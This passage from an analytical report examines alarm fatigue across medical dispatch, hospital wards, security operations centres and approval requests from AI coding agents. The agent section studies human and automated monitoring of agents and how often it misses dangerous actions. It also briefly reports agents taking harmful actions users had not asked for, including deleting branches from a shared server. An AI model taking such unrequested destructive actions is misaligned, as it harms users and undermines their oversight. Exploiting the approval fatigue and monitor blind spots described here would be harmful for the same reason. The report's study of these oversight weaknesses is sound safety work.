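| Arrests recognised | 85.0% | 77.5% |
| Other calls correctly left alone | 97.4% | 99.6% |
| Suspected arrests that were real | 17.8% | 55.8% |

The system showed dispatchers a random half of the software's alerts for suspected cardiac arrest and suppressed the rest. Among the 654 confirmed arrests in the final analysis, dispatchers recognised 93.1% with the alert and 90.5% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. They took 1.7 minutes to recognise an arrest in both groups, although the software had flagged it about 20 seconds earlier. The share of callers who received instructions for chest compressions did not differ significantly either.

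Blomberg and colleagues conclude that the dispatchers did not comply with the alerts. That may be true, but the trial could hardly have detected the 10-point improvement it was designed to find. The analysis included only arrests that the software had caught, and dispatchers recognised 90.5% of these unaided, apparently because they were easier for people too. Even perfect compliance would therefore have added only 9.5 points. A rough calculation from the published counts puts the real effect between a loss of about 2 points and a gain of about 7, so the alerts could have been useless or could have helped dispatchers recognise most of the arrests they would otherwise have missed.

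The dispatchers had another reason to be sceptical, besides the 82% of alerts that were false. An alert is useful only if the dispatcher hasn't already reached the same conclusion. Across the two groups, dispatchers missed 54 arrests that the software had detected, while 1,519 false alerts were for calls that had not received a full cardiac arrest response. So when the dispatcher disagreed with an alert, the alert was correct in roughly 3% of cases, or one in 29.

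The alert was probably still worth obeying. Following every alert would have meant 28 extra full responses for each additional arrest recognised, and would have increased ambulance dispatches by 2.7%. Few people would think that too much for a chance to restart someone's heart. Discounting an unreliable alarm can be reasonable, but it stops being so here because dispatchers learn from experience how often the alert is wrong, not how much worse it is to miss an arrest than to respond unnecessarily. If they were instructed to treat every alert as an arrest until the caller ruled it out, they would not have to make that judgement in seconds. The trial's protocol came close to this, since dispatchers who heeded an alert were to send an ambulance and a doctor at once, but they were still free to ignore the alert.

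### Quieter wards

Hospitals can remove many alarms without buying new monitors by widening the limits, fitting them to each patient, or adding a delay before the monitor sounds. In the Kenyan unit, a 30-second delay would have prevented up to 87% of the alarms. It would also delay every real alarm, but nurses on the Philadelphia ward typically took about ten minutes to respond to an alarm. If fewer alarms made them even a minute faster, children there would get help sooner despite the delay. A delay would be indefensible for a stopped heart, so each type of alarm needs its own setting.

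Philips (2026), which makes patient monitors, summarises a 2025 study by Yang and colleagues in two children's units. Alarms per patient per day fell by 75% in intensive care and by 82% in a cardiac unit, and a 74% reduction remained after two years. That lasting reduction is impressive because alarm programmes often fade once the project team leaves. Emergency calls for patients whose heart or breathing had stopped did not increase.

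That last result is weaker evidence than it seems, because such emergencies are rare. If a unit has ten a year, it could not distinguish a real 30% rise from chance. The result also shows at most that the quieter ward was no more dangerous, not that patients did better. To show an improvement, a hospital would have to measure how quickly nurses reach the patients who need them, before and after the change.

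Override rates can fall without any change in how staff respond to alerts. Ancker and colleagues describe a hospital where pharmacists overrode 93% of drug alerts before the hospital retired the irrelevant ones and 86% afterwards. Removing alerts that were always ignored is enough to produce this fall. If pharmacists accept 70 of 1,000 alerts and the hospital removes 500 of those they override, they still accept the same 70, but the override rate drops from 93% to 86%.

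*Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* (2021) measured care more directly by recording what intensive care nurses did after each alarm. An effective response meant checking the alarm, finding its cause, and either dealing with it or telling a doctor. After the nurses received a manual on alarm management, effective responses rose from 38.9% to 46.9%. For more than half of the alarms, nurses still responded late, only silenced the sound or did nothing.

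*LIVES2025 The Silent ICU* (2025), a conference report, describes a team in Rotterdam that is going further and removing audible alarms from the bedside altogether. One reason is that some patients say the sounds of intensive care stay with them after they go home. Less noise is worth having for its own sake, but it may improve safety less than the alarm counts suggest. If the Philadelphia nurses really did reach the alarms that mattered in under a minute, the needless ones mostly wasted their time rather than delaying rescues. The patients who stand to gain most are those whose real alarm looks just like their last 50 false ones, and they are so few that a study would need a very large number of beds to find out what happens to them.

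## Security analysts and users of AI agents: alert queues and requests for approval

Security analysts usually see their alarms as a list, whereas nurses hear theirs one at a time. The analysts work in a *security operations centre*, a team that watches an organisation's network for intruders, often around the clock. Detectors compare network activity with known signs of attack and send alerts. Another program collects the alerts, combines related ones into alarms and rates their severity. Analysts then work through the queue, closing each alarm or passing it to someone who can act on it.

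Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, collected 115 million alerts from one centre over four years, or almost one a second. No team could read them all, so the software's ranking largely determines which ones anyone looks at.

Even a highly rated alarm can go unanswered. In 2013 thieves used malicious software to steal customers' card data from the American retailer Target. A new detector had caught the software, and analysts in Bangalore passed the high-risk alarm to a team in Minneapolis, which did nothing. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) adds that the detector could have deleted the malicious file automatically, but Target's staff had switched that feature off. Many security centres do the same, because an automatic response to a false alarm can interrupt business.

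### Alarms that are correct but unimportant

Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 people who worked in security operations centres and interviewed 21 at seven centres. The "99% False Positives" in their title is one interviewee's estimate. Survey answers varied a lot. One person reported finding a real threat in one of every 100 alerts investigated, and another in 50 of every 200.

Most of that 99% were *benign triggers*, in which the detector correctly matches a pattern but the activity is legitimate. One customer sold a folding "drop table", and every sale set off an alarm for a database attack because the same words are a command that deletes data. At another centre, analysts investigated a flood of strange traffic that came from a security tool their colleagues had just installed without telling them. The software would need information about the business to avoid either alarm. As with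 nuisance alerts in air traffic control, a more sensitive detector wouldn't help.

Some analysts also have a reason to pass on alarms they doubt. Centres that monitor other companies' networks can look incompetent, or face fines, if they miss something. One engineer told Alahmadi and colleagues that most analysts were afraid not to report an alarm to the customer. This fear lowers the analyst's criterion for reporting, so the customer gets more false alarms.

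### Right decisions for the wrong reasons

In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) tested 12 analysts on six cases from their own centre. The analysts had their usual tools and 30 minutes to decide whether each case was a real threat and explain why. The centre did not use AI for this work, and the analysts could not use it in the study, so the results can't show how AI would change their decisions.

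The analysts were right in 60 of 72 decisions (83%), but gave a correct explanation in only 22. Counting blank answers as mistakes, they recognised the two real threats 19 times out of 24 and the four false alarms 41 times out of 48. In one case, a firewall rule for software developers had caused the alarms. Eleven analysts correctly called it a false alarm, but only one could say why. Some said it just felt normal.

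An analyst who closes alarms because they feel normal will also close an attack that resembles routine work. Still, five minutes per case is short, and some analysts may have understood more than they wrote down. The scoring was also open to dispute. Moosmann and colleagues scored one case as a false alarm, but in a footnote they call it a true alarm and say the computer involved should never have produced that traffic.

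Many analysts complained of missing information. Nearly all of what they wanted was in the logs or the centre's equipment database, but it was hard to find in the time available, as it was at Three Mile Island.

### Errors at the bottom of the list

Analysts notice the software's false alarms more easily than its misses because they open the alerts it ranks highest. They soon find out if one of these is harmless, but if the software ranks a real attack near the bottom, nobody opens that alert, and the mistake may stay hidden until the attacker does visible damage.

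Suppose a security centre gets 10,000 alerts a day, 50 of them from real attacks, and its analysts have time to open only the 500 ranked highest. If 40 of the attacks are in that group, the other ten are among the 9,500 alerts that nobody reads. The centre's records show 40 attacks found and none missed. If the software learns from the analysts' verdicts, it never gets a verdict on the low-ranked alerts, so it tends to keep ranking a type of attack low if it ranked it low at first.

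The centre could find out by opening a random sample of the low-ranked alerts. One day's sample of 100 would be too small, because it would contain no attack 90% of the time. After 30 days, the analysts would have opened 3,000 of 285,000 low-ranked alerts and would expect to find about three attacks. Each attack found represents 95 among all the low-ranked alerts, so three would suggest about 285 missed attacks, close to the true figure of 300. However, finding three is also compatible with any total from about 60 to 830. If the analysts found none, there could still be up to about 285 missed attacks.

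Sampling also takes a fifth of the analysts' time in this example. If the alerts ranked 401 to 500 contain two real attacks a day, the centre gives up those two to learn about the other ten. It could reduce this loss by sampling fewer alerts for longer, or by sampling more heavily just below the cut-off and adjusting the estimate to match. The sampled alerts should appear in the ordinary queue without their scores, because a low score may lead an analyst to dismiss them.

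Ranking can hide errors within a single document too. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a tool that marks doubtful claims in long AI answers. It uses the model's own probabilities to estimate how likely each claim is to have factual support, lists the least likely first and explains what might be wrong. It also marks possible contradictions within the text. Eighteen people used U-Lens on one answer and, on another, a simpler display that labelled every sentence as having low, medium or high support. They could make five checks per answer before handing the text to an imaginary teammate.

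With U-Lens, people finished in 22 minutes on average, compared with 29 with the simpler display. They used an average of 0.13 of their five checks on claims that were correct, compared with 1.75. But their verdicts on the claims they checked were not significantly more accurate (72.5% against 62.5%), so the tool helped more with directing people to errors than with recognising them.

Mei and colleagues don't report how many errors remained in the text that people handed over. Several participants worried about missed errors. One said of an error in an unmarked sentence, "there is no way I would verify that sentence". Another spent extra time on the unmarked parts when not in a hurry. Reserving one of the five checks for a random unmarked sentence would serve the same purpose as sampling the alert queue. With so few checks, though, the software's maker would have to combine results from many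 users to learn much.

### How often people approve an agent's requests

AI agents often ask permission for one action at a time, so no request ends up at the bottom of a list, but there may be hundreds of requests. Most of the published figures concern Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic. The company's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) describes Claude Code's original default, which was to ask before writing any file or running any shell command (a typed instruction to the computer).

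Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Neither explains the difference. Both figures exclude requests that users had chosen not to see. By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point turned off the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

Users give AI agents more control as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with 5% for new users.

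Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, but users who no longer see requests can't correct the agent by refusing one, so some refusals may have become interruptions. Many interruptions have little to do with catching mistakes. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical information or a correction, but another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start.

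### Whether people refuse harmful requests

It's impossible to tell from a 97% approval rate alone whether people are paying attention. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 requests are harmful. A careful user might refuse nine of those, plus 21 harmless ones because they would prefer a different method. A careless user might refuse 30 at random and stop, on average, 0.3 of the harmful ones. Both users approve 97% of requests, so telling them apart requires a record of which harmful requests each one approved or refused.

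Anthropic commissioned such a test with 1,053 paid software testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command that would not actually run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

This is much stronger evidence of inattention than the approval rate, but it probably overstates the problem because the testers were working in an artificial environment and had no code of their own to lose. Anthropic was also using the result to promote an automatic check as a replacement for human approval. The fall from 17% to 5% could come from repetition, from testers learning that the requests were always harmless, or from people who click quickly being more likely to reach 50 requests. Alarm fatigue in hospitals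 also has several possible explanations.

Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands. If they refused 3% of them, as ordinary users do, their sensitivity would be low, at about 0.8, and their criterion high, at about 1.5. Greater suspicion alone would not fix this, because with the same sensitivity and a balanced criterion they would stop 65% of dangerous commands but also refuse 35% of harmless ones, which would make the agent nearly unusable.

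The automatic check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The testers refused only six of the 116 it allowed, so using people as a second check would have raised the share of commands stopped in this test from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the automatic check blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, which suggests that both tended to miss the same commands.

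Figures from real use show a similar pattern but are harder to interpret. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. Users chose their own mode, and those who approve actions manually may do riskier work. An AI model graded the harm, and the comparison excludes unflagged sessions.

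The same users reject 39% of the plans an agent shows them, compared with 3% of its requests for single actions. This shows that they don't approve everything put in front of them, but it doesn't measure how well they spot danger, since they may reject a plan just because they want a different feature. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that people make most of the decisions about what to do and the agent makes most of those about how to do it. Users are used to making the kind of judgement needed to review a plan, but often not the kind needed to review a shell command.

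### What each design asks of the person

Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have used the automatic check by default. It is one of several alternatives to approving every step.

| Design | What the person has to do | What may get through |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every step | Stay alert through many harmless requests | A harmful request late in a long session |
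| Approve only risky or irreversible steps | Judge a few requests, many of them difficult | Harmful steps that the software rates as safe |
| Agent asks when unsure | Answer the agent's questions | Mistakes the agent makes with confidence |
| Review afterwards | Search finished work for errors | Damage that nobody can undo |

Requests for approval are more worth reading when they are limited to risky steps. In Claude Code's automatic mode, the agent can read files and edit those inside the project without a check, because the user can inspect and reverse the edits later. A separate AI model checks the other actions. In tests that Anthropic describes, this model blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions by the company's staff and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

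Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions that need checking, of which ten are dangerous. At those rates, the model would block about 40 harmless actions and eight dangerous ones. If a person reviewed only the blocked actions, one in six of the actions they saw would be dangerous, compared with one in 1,000 if they reviewed everything. The other two dangerous actions would go ahead unseen, like the attacks at the bottom of the alert queue, but reviewing a random sample of allowed actions would help reveal them. In practice, when Claude Code blocks an action, the agent first looks for a safer method, and the user takes over only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

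In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. A user who asks an agent to "clean up" a set of changes, for instance, has not clearly agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Users are well placed to settle whether they agreed because they know what they meant.

Asking only about irreversible steps would cut the number of requests further. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of agents' actions through its programming interface are irreversible, which would mean about one request per 125 actions. However, that estimate came from an AI model that assessed each action in isolation, without full information about what the customer's system did next.

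An agent that stops when unsure could use the same calculation as Horvitz's email assistant and ask when the answer is worth the interruption. Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, which is some evidence that it asks more when it has reason to be unsure. On complex tasks, it also stops to ask more often than users interrupt it. But only 11% of its stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting, while 35% were to offer a choice of approaches.

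This design also fails when the agent misunderstands something but is sure it has understood, because it then has no reason to ask. In one incident at Anthropic, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work on a project) from a shared server.

Reviewing the work afterwards avoids interruptions and lets the person see how the steps fit together. It suits edits the user can reverse, but not actions like deleting a database or sending an email. The reviewer also has to decide what to check. In Faas and colleagues' workshops, some people liked concentrating on student answers that were easy and enjoyable to grade. That may keep reviewers motivated, but the errors they find won't show how often the AI fails on difficult answers.

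### Twenty minutes to check one answer

More time doesn't guarantee a better review. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 106 freelancers 48 two-choice questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants first stated how confident they were in each choice, then saw an answer with reasons from GPT-4. They knew that these answers were right most of the time but not always; the actual rate was 75%. They then researched the question online without AI for about 20 minutes, roughly 80 times as long per item as the graders in the workshops had, and gave a final probability.

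Doing research made participants more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong, although their confidence rose more when it was right. They finished with 74% of their answers correct. The half who also received a list of points to investigate, written by the same AI, scored 73%. Accepting every AI answer without research would have scored 75%.

Recchia and colleagues attribute the misplaced confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. An answer about a Lojban sentence might translate five words correctly and get the sixth wrong. A person who looks up only the first five will find them all correct, and may feel surer of the conclusion without having checked the sixth.

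The experiment doesn't fully establish that explanation. The AI may have been wrong on the questions where online sources are most misleading, so people might have become more confident in the wrong answer even without seeing the AI's. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare how people's confidence changed on those questions with and without the AI's answer.

Ten other people did the research without seeing the AI's answers and also averaged 73%. Two of them scored about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 participants who saw the AI's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. The standard deviation of their scores was 12 percentage points, compared with 4 for people who saw the AI's answer alone. This suggests that the AI's answers drew people towards the same conclusions, helping weaker participants but holding back stronger ones. Ten people are too few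 to be sure, particularly as they were not assigned to that group at random.

An earlier experiment in the same paper tested a possible remedy. In it, 192 people each answered four questions while chatting with GPT-3.5, GPT-4's predecessor. Half of them first read arguments the AI had written for both possible answers, similar to the Navy's table of evidence for and against an attack. This group moved less towards the AI's preferred answer and was more accurate when that answer was wrong. Its overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the other group, but the difference was not statistically significant, and neither group beat the AI's own 75%.
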